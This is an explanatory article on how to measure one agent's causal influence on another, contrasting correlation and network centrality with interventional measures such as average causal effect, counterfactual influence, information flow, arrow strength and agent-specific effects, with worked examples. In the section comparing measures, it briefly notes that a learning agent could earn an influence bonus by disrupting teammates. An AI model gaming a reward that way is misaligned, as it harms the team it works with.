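# Measuring the Causal Influence of One Agent on Another, and Why Correlation and Centrality Fall Short

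## What it means for one agent to influence another

Causal influence between agents is the difference that one agent makes to what another does. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as a person, an animal, a trading program, a robot that learns by reinforcement (trial and error with a numerical reward), or software built around a language model. Agents that share a market, a forum or a herd often behave in correlated ways. One deer bolts and the rest follow, or two analysts repeatedly reach the same verdict. The causal question is how much of this correlation comes from one agent changing another's behaviour, and how much would have occurred anyway. The standard way to make this question precise is to ask what an agent would have done if someone had intervened from outside to change another agent's behaviour.

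At each step, an agent receives an *observation*, such as a message, a price or the sight of another animal, and takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the environment's states, the observations, the messages and the actions in one run of the whole system. The *source agent* is the one whose influence is in question, and the *target agent* is the one whose behaviour may change because of it. A source can influence a target only through something the target observes, either directly or through a chain of other agents and events. If nothing the target observes depends on what the source does, the source has no influence on the target, however similarly they behave.

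This question matters whenever people treat agreement as evidence. In a common set-up for language models, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. If three copies end on the same answer, that may be three pieces of evidence, or one decision that two of them copied. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) points out that we can't tell which from a transcript alone. Models also change their answers without seeing other responses, so Batra and colleagues ran the same agents on the same questions for the same number of turns with the other agents' responses removed. They attributed only the difference between the two conditions to debate. On questions with a fixed set of options and a known answer, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, so anyone who treated unanimity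 as independent confirmation would have been misled more often.

### Three answers in use

Several studies of Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, infer influence from who is connected to whom. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, computed a centrality score (a rating of each agent's importance from the pattern of links) and concluded that a small core of highly rated agents drives what spreads on the site. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) likewise treats the number of agents who comment on an agent's posts as the main driver of its influence. But neither study altered what a central agent posted, so neither shows what the other agents would have done without those posts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found very little sign that agents on Moltbook adapt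 to the partners they interact with, and called the pattern "interaction without influence". Their study is also observational, so it does not prove that well-connected agents have no influence, but it gives reason to doubt that a comment link means one agent changed another.

Another common approach is to look for association in the record, by checking whether A's behaviour predicts B's. Transfer entropy measures how much a source's past improves prediction of a target beyond the target's own past. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) adapts this measure to the meaning of text and reports "directed influence asymmetries" in persuasion and argument. Reading a log and naming the step that ruined a run also relies on association, even when the reader is an expert or a capable language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs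 an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned this way cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it.

Influence can also mean how the target responds when someone intervenes on the source. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) reruns a message between two language-model agents, keeping the task and earlier conversation fixed, and measures the effect on the probability the receiver assigns to each candidate answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) returns to one step of a run, samples a new action from the same policy, and measures the shift in the distribution of outcomes. In philosophy, the underlying idea is called the interventionist account of causation, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits to Woodward. On this account, a causal claim is a claim about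 what happens under interventions.

The right answer depends on how one plans to use it. Someone who only wants to forecast B's next move can use any good predictor, regardless of why it works. But people who ask which agent is swaying the others usually plan to mute an agent, retrain it, or give it credit. They need to know what will happen when they change something, and they can't infer that from a map or a correlation without further assumptions.

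### Structural causal models and interventions

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations that says how each variable comes about. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables that come from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For two agents, an equation might read

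B := f(A, N)

where N is noise, meaning everything else that bears on B's action. The sign ":=" marks a direction. A change in A alters B, but a change in B does nothing to A. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the graph of the model.

An intervention, written do(A = a), deletes A's own equation, puts the constant a in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. This gives two quantities that are easy to confuse. P(B | A = a) describes B in those runs where A happened to do a. P(B | do(A = a)) describes B when somebody makes A do a in every run. According to Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, the two coincide only if the dependence between A and B is due to A's influence on B, with no common cause behind it. When A takes the values 0 and 1, the *average causal effect* of A on B is

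ACE(A → B) = E[B | do(A = 1)] − E[B | do(A = 0)]

or, when B is also 0 or 1, the change in the probability that B = 1.

A medical example in the chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how far apart the two quantities can be. In its invented population, doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease ever have high blood pressure. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everybody took it, and 40% would if nobody did. The drug therefore lowers the survival rate by 15 percentage points, even though the rate is 42 points higher among those who take it.

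In that example, resistance is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so the two are correlated whether or not one acts on the other. Among agents, a confounder may be a news item they all read. It can also be unobserved, and *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) treats the hidden strategic intent behind recorded behaviour as a confounder of this kind.

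A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and selecting data based on it can create a misleading correlation between them. Suppose agents A and B each toss their own fair coin to decide whether to raise an alarm, with no contact between them, and an engineer keeps only the logs with at least one alarm. Three equally likely cases remain: A alone, B alone, or both. In the saved logs, B always raised an alarm when A was silent, but did so only half the time when A raised one. A's alarms therefore seem to hold B back, although the engineer's selection produced the whole pattern. Archives that hold only failed runs can mislead in the same way.

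Causal inference textbooks usually assume that treating one unit does not affect other units' outcomes. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives vaccination as a case where this fails, since one person's risk of infection depends on whether another is vaccinated. Applied to agents, the assumption would rule out the influence we want to measure. The simplest fix is to take the whole run as the unit and treat A's and B's actions as variables within it. This requires assuming that runs do not affect each other, which can fail if agents retain memory from one run to the next.

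### Three systems with the same data

A record of two agents' behaviour can reveal little about what produced it. In a small example, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, once per run. Three different mechanisms could produce their choices.

In system 1, the shared-signal system, a fair coin produces a signal S. Agent A copies S with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. Agent B does the same, and its errors are independent of A's. Neither agent observes the other.

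In system 2, A leads. A tosses a fair coin, and B sees the result. B copies it with probability 0.82 and otherwise does the opposite.

In system 3, where B leads, B tosses the coin and A copies B with probability 0.82.

With a shared signal, the two agree when both copy correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both slip (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which adds up to 0.82. When one of them leads, they agree with probability 0.82 by construction. In every case each agent chooses 1 half the time, so all three systems have this joint distribution:

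| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| A = 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

For two fair coins, the correlation is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, or 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The mutual information, which is how much knowing one choice reduces uncertainty about the other, is about 0.32 bits. Both figures, and anything else one could compute from the table, are the same in all three systems.

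Suppose we intervene and force A to choose 1. In the shared-signal system, A no longer depends on S, but B still follows S and chooses 1 with probability 0.5. That probability is the same when we force A to choose 0, so A has zero effect on B. In the system where A leads, B chooses 1 with probability 0.82 after do(A = 1) and 0.18 after do(A = 0), an effect of 0.64. In the system where B leads, forcing A stops A from copying B but doesn't change B's coin flip, so the effect is again zero. Forcing B instead of A distinguishes the two systems in which A has no effect.

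| System | Correlation | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared signal | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. A leads | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3. B leads | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

No statistic of A and B alone can tell these systems apart, because they produce the same four numbers, and more runs would only estimate those numbers more precisely. The true effect need not be either 0 or 0.64. Half the runs have A = 1 and half have A = 0, and no run shows what B would have done under the other value of A. Filling in these missing outcomes in the least and most favourable ways gives a range of possible effects of A on B from −0.18 to 0.82, so even a strong positive correlation does not fix the sign of the effect.

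Recording the signal as well does not settle whether A influences B. Suppose S is instead a message that A sends: A tosses a coin, S copies A with probability 0.9, and B copies S with probability 0.9. The joint distribution of A, S and B is the same as in the shared-signal system, but now A's effect on B is 0.64. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, make the same point with storks, babies and economic development: three graphs with different causal arrows imply the same pattern of independence among the three variables. Distinguishing the shared signal from the message requires information beyond the joint distribution, such as a timestamp showing that S existed before A acted.

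Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model there is another that yields the same observational data but different answers about interventions. They also give an example in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent, yet giving everyone the treatment raises the chance of recovery from one half to three quarters. This happens because the patients it would help are the ones who ordinarily never receive it. An analyst who drops uncorrelated pairs of agents could therefore discard a real influence.

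Interventions show how A affects B on average, but they cannot always answer a *counterfactual* question, which asks what would have happened in one particular run had one thing been different. Wang and colleagues illustrate the gap with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. Saying heads or tails makes no difference on average, but this time saying tails would have won you $10,000. The system in which A leads has the same gap. Suppose both agents chose 1 in a particular run. If B copies A apart from an independent slip, as described, B would certainly have chosen 0 had A done so. But suppose B instead copies A outright with probability 0.64 and otherwise tosses its own coin. Every experiment on A would give the same probabilities, 0.82 and 0.18, yet the chance that B would have switched in that run is only 0.64/0.82, or about 78%.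 Establishing that A swayed B in a single run therefore requires more knowledge of how B works than establishing that A tends to sway B.

### What a claim of influence has to specify

Even when the mechanism is fully known, "the influence of A on B" is not yet a defined quantity. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers should define a study's target, the *estimand*, precisely and outside any statistical model. For influence between agents, that means specifying what is changed, what it is compared with, which outcome is measured, and over what time.

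Epidemiologists have argued for years about how exactly to specify the change whose effect they are measuring, with obesity as the standard case. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports Hernán and Taubman's view that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined, since exercise and liposuction may lower weight equally but affect survival differently. The article objects that such strictness would stop epidemiologists from treating states like obesity as causes at all. That objection seems fair for people, whose weight nobody can simply set, but it has less force for software agents, where one can usually say exactly what to replace. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an audit of models that pass each other internal activations instead of text, swaps the message, holds the receiver's context, weights, prompt template and decoding procedure fixed, and requires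 that no other path between the agents change. Without such detail, "changing agent A" could mean editing one sentence, removing A, or giving it a new policy. If A gets a new policy, it also matters whether the other agents learn of the change in time to adjust their own policies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes this distinction in its account of interventions. A's past action may also have left traces both in the history that another agent sees and in the state of the world around that agent, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp treat separately. Correcting A's mistaken message while leaving the file that A damaged therefore measures only part of the effect of what A did.

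The measured size of an influence can depend on the comparison alone. Where A leads, forcing A to 1 raises B's chance of choosing 1 by 0.64 compared with forcing A to 0, and by 0.32 compared with letting A flip its coin, and both figures are correct. For this reason, *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests persuasion, deception and coercion between language models, separates two comparisons. One is between runs where the source agent attempted influence and runs where it did not, and the other is between runs where it had a prompt to influence and runs without one. The experimenter controls the prompt, so the comparison by prompt is an ordinary intervention. The agent partly decides whether to attempt influence, so the comparison by attempt could also reflect whatever led it to try.

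The choice of outcome can hide an influence entirely. Janzing and colleagues describe a variable that equals 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ. Let A's action be one of the coins and B's action be the variable. Forcing A from 0 to 1 reverses B's action in every run, but B still chooses 1 half the time, so the average causal effect is zero. Counting how often B chooses 1 therefore misses the influence, but examining B's action separately for each value of the other coin shows that A controls it completely.

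Time matters because an effect can fade, build up or arrive late. If B starts afresh each round, A's effect of 0.64 in this round falls to zero in the next. If B remembers, or if others repeat what B did, the effect may outlast anything A says later. Batra and colleagues ran their main debates for three rounds and a subset of questions for twelve. In the longer debates, agents that began in disagreement converged quickly and then mostly stayed in agreement. A peer's message could therefore have a modest effect on the next answer but a lasting effect on the group's final position.

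## Measuring the effect of one agent's action by intervention

The average causal effect is the simplest interventional measure. It works well when there are two specific options, such as A posting a warning or staying silent, and one outcome, such as whether B sells. Its sign shows whether the warning makes a sale more or less likely.

An average can hide a large change. Suppose B would hold nothing without a rumour from A, but after hearing it bets heavily, on a rise half the time and on a fall half the time. B's average position is zero with or without the rumour. Janzing and colleagues note that the average effect captures only changes in a distribution's mean. If B is instead choosing between turning left, turning right and waiting, the choices have no natural mean.

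Most other measures therefore compare whole probability distributions. The usual tool is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

which is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. Take the system in which A tosses a fair coin and B copies it with probability 0.82. After A chooses 1, B chooses 1 with probability 0.82, but averaged over A's coin that probability is 0.5. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.82 × log₂(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 × log₂(0.18/0.5), or about 0.32 bits. Much of the disagreement over how to measure influence is about which two distributions to compare.

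### Influence on a single decision

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought this kind of comparison into reinforcement learning, in work they published at a conference in 2019. They wanted agents to coordinate, so they gave each source agent a bonus at every step for changing what other agents did. For a source A and a target B, the bonus is

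influence = D[ p(b | a, o, m) ‖ Σ p(a′ | o, m) p(b | a′, o, m) ]

where the sum runs over the actions a′ that A might have taken. Here a is the action A did take, o is what B observes, and m is B's memory, meaning the internal state of its neural network. The distribution on the left is B's policy given A's actual action. The one on the right is B's policy averaged over A's possible actions, with more weight on those A was more likely to take. With several targets, the bonuses add up. This quantity, *counterfactual influence*, is easy to compute for someone who has B's network: keep o and m as they were, swap A's action for another, run the network again and read off the new probabilities.

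The result is causal because B's observation and memory are held fixed while A's action is swapped. In the shared-signal system, A and B both copy S. If B's observation includes S, swapping A's action doesn't change B's policy, so the influence is zero. An analyst who left S out and used the logged frequencies of B's action given A's would get 0.32 bits, all of it spurious. B's memory must also be held fixed because an earlier event may have shaped both agents' current actions. Jaques and colleagues could hold all of this fixed because they had built the agents and could store every input, but an analyst with only a log of actions usually can't.

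In the basic version, A must choose before B, so A can influence B but not the reverse. If each responded to the other's action in the same timestep, the causal graph would contain a loop. With more than two agents, the agents are divided into sources and targets, and all the sources move first. Jaques and colleagues later removed this restriction by measuring the effect of A's action on what B does in the next timestep, which lets every agent influence every other.

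The basic version also needs access to B's policy, which a separately trained agent would not have. In another experiment, each agent therefore trained a second network to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. It then fed alternative actions of its own into this model and computed its bonus from the predictions. Jaques and colleagues gave the bonus only when the target was in view, because the predictions were more accurate then. The result is A's estimate of its influence, which could be poor for actions A rarely takes, because the model learns from what the agents actually did.

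They tested the bonus in two games, *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate, though each has an incentive not to. Agents with the bonus earned more collective reward than agents without it. In one run of *Cleanup*, the agent that received the bonus learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. When it started moving, another agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and the measured influence was high.

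In an experiment where agents also sent each other symbols, Jaques and colleagues measured how much each symbol changed the listener's next action, a quantity close to what other researchers call the causal influence of communication. An agent's influence exceeded its own mean in less than 10% of timesteps. A few timesteps with high influence pulled the mean above the level of a typical timestep. Anyone who checked only a handful of timesteps could easily miss these and conclude that the agents were ignoring each other.

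Jaques and colleagues call their measure counterfactual because it holds the particular situation fixed and changes only A's action. However, it compares probabilities, so it does not show that B would have acted differently on that occasion. The two versions of B described earlier both give 0.32 bits because they have the same probabilities, even though they differ in how likely B was to switch in a given run.

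### When the source always does the same thing

Suppose A always chooses 1 and B always copies A. Forcing A to choose 0 would make B choose 0 in every run, so the average causal effect is 1, the largest possible. But the counterfactual influence is zero. Because A chooses 1 with probability 1, the average over A's actions includes only the action A took, and the formula compares B's policy with itself.

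If B copies A perfectly and A chooses 1 with probability 0.99, A's influence is about 0.014 bits when it chooses 1 and 6.6 bits when it chooses 0. The average over A's choices is only 0.08 bits. Agents often become more predictable as they learn, so this kind of measure can fall during training even if the target responds exactly as before. The same problem arises with a language model that always outputs its most probable word.

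Zero is sometimes the right answer. Counterfactual influence, averaged over A's own choices, is the mutual information between A's action and B's in the given situation. It measures how much of the variation in B's action comes from variation in A's, so it is zero if A's action never varies. But zero is badly misleading for someone who plans to retrain or replace A, because the new agent may well choose 0.

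Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by replacing A's policy with a uniform random choice among all of A's possible actions. They then measure the mutual information between that action and B's next state, given A's current state. In the example where A always chooses 1, this gives 1 bit. The measure describes a situation rather than a particular action. A robot has a lot of influence on another when it is close and in the other's path, whatever it does next, and little when it is far away and out of the path. Du and colleagues also prove that if an influence shows up under one policy that gives every action some chance, it shows up under every such policy. The size of the influence in bits still depends on how often the policy chooses each action.

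Du and colleagues compared their method, which chooses A's actions uniformly at random, with a version that took them from stored experience generated by a mixture of older policies. The random version performed clearly better in a pursuit game with five predators. Du and colleagues also measure A's effect on B's next state, whereas Jaques and colleagues measure its effect on B's action. If A blocks B's path, B's state changes even if B keeps choosing to move forward.

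The *channel capacity* from A to B is the maximum of the mutual information over all possible distributions of A's actions. Janzing and colleagues describe it as potential influence, as opposed to the factual influence that A has with its usual behaviour. They prefer factual influence, partly because the capacity can depend on actions that A rarely takes, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data.

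Channel capacity is also the basis of *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent has over its own future. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents. Each agent's empowerment is the capacity from its own sequence of actions to its own later state, and other agents' actions count as noise that reduces it. In one of the paper's simulations, an elastic tendon joined two motorised pendulums, each acting to maximise its own empowerment. Both could reach the upright position when their strengths were similar, but when one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon.

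Empowerment can therefore lead one agent to dominate another, but it does not itself measure the first agent's influence on the second. Shah and colleagues say that it could in principle do so and leave this to future work. Their calculation does include a closer measure of influence, which is how much a small change in one agent's actions would alter another's later state. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the average size of this effect was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the nearest pairs and 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the most distant. These figures apply only to small departures from what the flock would do without steering.

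### Following an action over several steps

A measure that stops at B's next action or next state misses effects that take longer to appear. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two predators hunting together. One steps aside, which brings it no closer to the prey and has little immediate effect, but lets the other reach a better position a few steps later.

Their method starts from a recorded moment and builds several branches. One branch keeps A's actual action. Each of the others, 64 in their main experiments, replaces it with a different valid action and leaves the state and the other agents' current actions unchanged. If the random draw happens to produce the action A really took, the method draws again whenever another valid action exists, so a deterministic source does not automatically score zero. A learned model of the environment then predicts the next few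 steps of each branch. After the first step, every agent follows its own policy again, so the predictions include the teammates' reactions and even effects that travel through a third agent. The score is

score = Σ w(h) × average distance between a teammate's state in the actual branch and in an alternative branch, h steps later

where the sum runs over the steps h up to some horizon H, the average covers all teammates and all alternatives, and the weights w(h) add up to 1.

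Looking further ahead helps only while the model's predictions remain good. On three maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark, agents trained with this score won an average of 82.5% of games with a horizon of one step, 88.8% with three steps and 68.2% with ten. Yu and colleagues also tested how well the predicted differences separated actions with large true effects from actions with small ones. The result was 0.90 at three steps and 0.49 at ten, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This second test is better evidence about the measure, because a bonus can improve training without measuring influence accurately.

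When agents act at random, an agent may choose differently in two branches even if A's action made no difference. The distance between two individual predicted futures can then be positive without any influence from A. Using the same random draws in every branch would reduce this problem, as would comparing the distributions of many futures.

### Information flow

Outside reinforcement learning, Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already built a measure of influence from mutual information and interventions. They compare it to putting dye in a river. Mutual information shows that two places contain the same water, but to find out whether water flows from one to the other, you add something upstream and look for it downstream. In their measure, someone sets A's action from outside, and the *information flow* is the mutual information between the imposed action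 and B's response:

I(A → B) = Σ P(a) P(b | do(a)) log₂ [ P(b | do(a)) / Σ P(a′) P(b | do(a′)) ]

The outer sum runs over the values a and b, and the inner one over a′. Like counterfactual influence, information flow compares B's response to one action with B's average response. But it averages over all of A's actions, and it uses the probabilities that would hold under intervention, so a common cause can't contribute to it.

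One can also set other variables at the same time. To compute the flow from A to B *imposing* C, written I(A → B | do(C)), one sets C to each of its values, works out how A would then behave, and measures A's effect on B under those conditions. An example from Ay and Polani, adapted here to agents, shows why this is useful. Suppose A and C are advisers who repeat the same coin toss, and B hears both. In one version, B follows A and ignores C. In another, B follows A when the advisers agree and tosses its own coin when they disagree. The advisers always agree in ordinary runs, so the two versions produce identical records. But when C's advice is imposed, the flow from A to B is 1 bit in the version where B ignores C and about 0.31 bits in the version where B follows A only if the advisers agree.

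Which variables to impose depends on the question. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, explain that isolating A's direct effect on B requires imposing B's other direct causes, including B's own past state where that matters, or at least enough variables to block every indirect path. They also describe ways to calculate the flow without running an experiment, for example by using known rules of the system or by adjusting for suitable background variables in recorded data. The adjustment requires every relevant combination of values to occur in the record, so it would fail with the two advisers, because they never disagree in the record.

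### Cutting the connection between two agents

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the connection between A and B instead of on A. They picture the arrow from A to B as a wire that carries A's action to B. Someone cuts the wire and feeds B's end with random actions, which occur as often as A's do but have nothing to do with what A is doing at the time. A itself carries on as normal, and so does everything else that depends on A. The *strength* of the arrow is the divergence between the system's behaviour before the cut and after it. If B has one other direct cause, C, this is

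strength(A → B) = Σ P(a, b, c) log₂ [ P(b | a, c) / Σ P(a′) P(b | a′, c) ]

They illustrate this with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from choosing the vaccine to becoming infected means giving out the same number of doses at random. The arrow's strength measures how much this would change the relationship between age, choice and infection.

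This approach works in the earlier case where the average causal effect fails, in which A and C are independent fair coins and B is 1 exactly when they differ (B = A xor C). Before the cut, A and C together determine B, so the value of B that occurs had probability 1. After the cut, an unrelated fair coin replaces A as B's input, so the same value has probability ½. The ratio of these probabilities is 2 in every run, so the arrow strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The information flow from A to B is zero if nobody imposes C and 1 bit if somebody does. Counterfactual influence is also 1 bit, provided that B's observation includes C.

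If C is a private coin inside B that the analyst has not modelled, B looks like a fair coin whatever A does, and the arrow strength is also zero. No measure can recover the influence from A and B alone, because their joint distribution is the same as if B had ignored A.

Janzing and colleagues justify their definition with five postulates about what a measure of causal strength should do:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the causal graph without those arrows must still be compatible with the data. Otherwise someone could delete an arrow as negligible and be left with a graph that the data rule out.
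- If the arrow from A to B is the only thing that connects them, its strength should equal their mutual information. There is no common cause and no influence in the other direction, so the arrow produces all of the dependence.
- The strength should depend only on how B responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs. How A came to its action is irrelevant to what passes from A to B.
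- The strength should be at least as large as the mutual information between A and B given B's other direct causes, since only the arrow could produce that remaining dependence.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so should every arrow in the set. If it is safe to remove all of them, it should be safe to remove any one.

The average causal effect is zero in the xor case, but without the arrow from A the graph could not explain why A's action determines B's once we know C, so this measure fails the first postulate. Janzing and colleagues also object to information flow. Imposing C changes how A behaves if C influences A, but not if A influences C. The flow from A to B imposing C can therefore differ between two systems in which B responds to A and C in the same way, which violates the third postulate.

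The difference is clearest when A copies C and B = A xor C. The two inputs always match, so B is always 0 and A's action carries no information about it. Imposing C also fixes A, so A can't vary and the information flow is zero. But B's constant value still depends on A. Cutting the arrow from A would turn B into a coin toss, so the arrow strength is 1 bit.

The fourth postulate sets only a minimum for a similar reason. Suppose A copies C, and B copies A and ignores C. Once we know C, learning A's action gives us no more information about B, so the conditional mutual information is zero, even though A alone determines what B does. The arrow strength is again 1 bit.

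Cutting one arrow at a time can still miss an influence. Janzing and colleagues describe an error-correcting code in which several components each pass on the same bit and a receiver takes the majority. Similarly, suppose three agents relay the same verdict to a chair, who follows the majority. Cutting off any one of them changes nothing because the other two still agree, so each arrow has a strength of zero. Cutting off all three makes the chair's decision random, so their combined strength is 1 bit. Conversely, if n agents each copy A's coin, the arrows from A have a combined strength of n bits, even though the coin holds only one bit of information.

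### Choosing a measure

The table compares the measures in four cases. In every case that includes C, B observes C, and the information flow is computed with C imposed. For the last column, A's action is drawn uniformly at random, as in Du and colleagues' method, but the outcome is B's action and C is kept fixed. All figures except the average effect are in bits.

| Case | Average effect | Counterfactual influence | Information flow | Arrow strength | Uniformly random A |
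|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tosses a fair coin, B copies it with probability 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A always chooses 1, B copies A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C are independent fair coins, B = A xor C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C is a fair coin, A copies C, B = A xor C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The measures based on A's usual behaviour all give zero when A's action never varies. Arrow strength does better when A's action varies between situations but is predictable within each, because it feeds B actions drawn from A's behaviour across all situations. Drawing A's action uniformly gives a positive result in every row, but if an agent only ever uses three of a thousand possible actions, its score mostly reflects actions it would never take.

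The average causal effect on a well-chosen outcome is usually enough for deciding between two specific options, such as muting an agent or leaving it alone, and it is the easiest measure to explain. Counterfactual influence suits questions about a particular decision, such as which of an agent's messages moved another agent most. Random actions or channel capacity are better when A's policy is about to change, since A's past behaviour is a poor guide to what the new policy will do. Arrow strength measures how much a system relies on one connection when it runs normally. Information flow with other variables imposed separates A's effect from those of B's other inputs, as with the two advisers. For any of these measures, the outcome has to cover several steps if the effect may be slow.

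Assigning credit or blame may require a different measure. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, consider a late train A that delays train B, which in turn delays train C. Getting B to run on time would help C, so B has a large effect by the usual definition. But B may only have passed on A's delay. To measure what B itself added, they leave B's normal response to A in place and vary only the noise in B's own equation. If B's delay always equals A's, B's *intrinsic contribution* is zero. Similarly, if an agent forwards another agent's false claim, blocking the message might prevent the damage even though the forwarding agent did not introduce the error.

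None of these numbers measures whether an influence is good or bad. A divergence is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish steering B towards the prey from steering B away from it. The average causal effect has a sign, but it indicates only which way B's behaviour moved. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn their influence bonus by affecting others in uncooperative ways. Yu and colleagues give the example of a predator that spoils the hunt by strongly changing its teammate's route. Their method multiplies each agent's influence score by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team's prospects have just improved by more than expected. Without this adjustment, the team's final score in a pursuit game fell from 57.6 to 47.3. But the adjustment is the same for every agent at a given step, so an agent that got in the way can still receive a bonus if its teammates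 did well enough to make up for it.

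## Effects that pass through other agents and through their strategies

Much of an agent's influence passes through other agents. A trader's warning may empty a market mostly because others sell in response and still others react to those sales. To trace such effects, researchers draw the system *unrolled over time*, with a separate point for each agent at each step. The drawing has no loops even if two agents keep responding to each other, because each response comes a step later.

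Suppose A may post a warning at step 1. B reads A's post and then sells or holds. C sees both the post and B's trade before choosing.

```
step 1          step 2          step 3

  A ───────────▶  B ───────────▶  C
  │                               ▲
  └───────────────────────────────┘
```

B sells with probability 0.9 if A posts a warning and 0.1 if A doesn't. C sells with a probability of 0.1, plus 0.2 if there was a warning, plus 0.5 if B sold. C's probability of selling is therefore 0.75 with the warning and 0.15 without it, and the *total effect* of A on C is the difference, 0.60. The *direct effect* is the change in C's probability when C sees the warning but B behaves as if there had been none, which is 0.2. The *indirect effect* is the change when B reacts to the warning but C doesn't see it, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both are *path-specific effects*, in which the change travels only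 along chosen arrows in the causal graph and every other arrow transmits the value it would have had without the change. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which agents the graph includes. If we added a fourth agent that forwards A's post to C, the direct effect would become an indirect one.

Here the two parts add up to the total, but only because C's rule is a simple sum. Suppose B always copies A, and C sells only if there was a warning and B sold. The total effect is now 1. The direct effect is zero because it is measured with B not selling, and the indirect effect is zero because it is measured with C seeing no warning. The usual remedy is to measure one of the parts backwards, starting from the run with the warning. If we hide the warning from C but let B sell anyway, C stops selling, so the direct effect becomes 1 and the parts add up to the right total. If we measured B's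 part backwards instead, B's route would get all the credit, so the split depends on a convention even though the total is well defined.

### Effects through chosen agents

A long run can contain exponentially many paths from an action to an outcome, and few of them mean much on their own. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the paths by agent. An *agent-specific effect* is how much an action changes an outcome through the responses of chosen agents. The outcome can be anything later in the run, such as whether a patient survives, whereas the single-step measures described earlier only capture the effect on another agent's action.

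The main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. The *total counterfactual effect* of recommending E instead is how much the patient's chance of survival would have changed, including through everything that followed from the new recommendation. A large effect doesn't mean that E is the better treatment, because E might have alarmed the clinician into overriding it with something else.

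With a single decision, a path-specific effect can isolate the clinician's part by showing the clinician recommendation E but still giving the patient C if the clinician accepts it. With several decisions, this method can miss the clinician's effect. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient becomes critical. Under C, the patient declined too slowly to trigger a takeover. Under E, the patient would have become critical at once, and the clinician would have taken over and saved them. The path-specific effect is zero because the patient still gets C, so their condition doesn't change and the clinician never reacts. Yet E would have worked only because of that reaction. Letting the patient receive E captures the reaction, but a clinician who accepts every recommendation can then get a positive score for what the drug did.

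The agent-specific effect avoids both errors by combining three versions of the run:

1. The AI recommends E, and everything follows from that. This version supplies the clinician's actions.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. This version supplies the AI's later recommendations.
3. The AI recommends C and then repeats its later recommendations from version 2, while the clinician repeats their actions from version 1.

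The effect is the difference in survival between version 3 and the actual run. In the example, version 3 includes the takeover, so the effect is 1 if the clinician's treatment also works on a patient who received C. For the clinician who accepts everything, version 3 is the same as the actual run, so the effect is 0. However, no hospital could observe version 3, because the clinician responds to an emergency that isn't happening.

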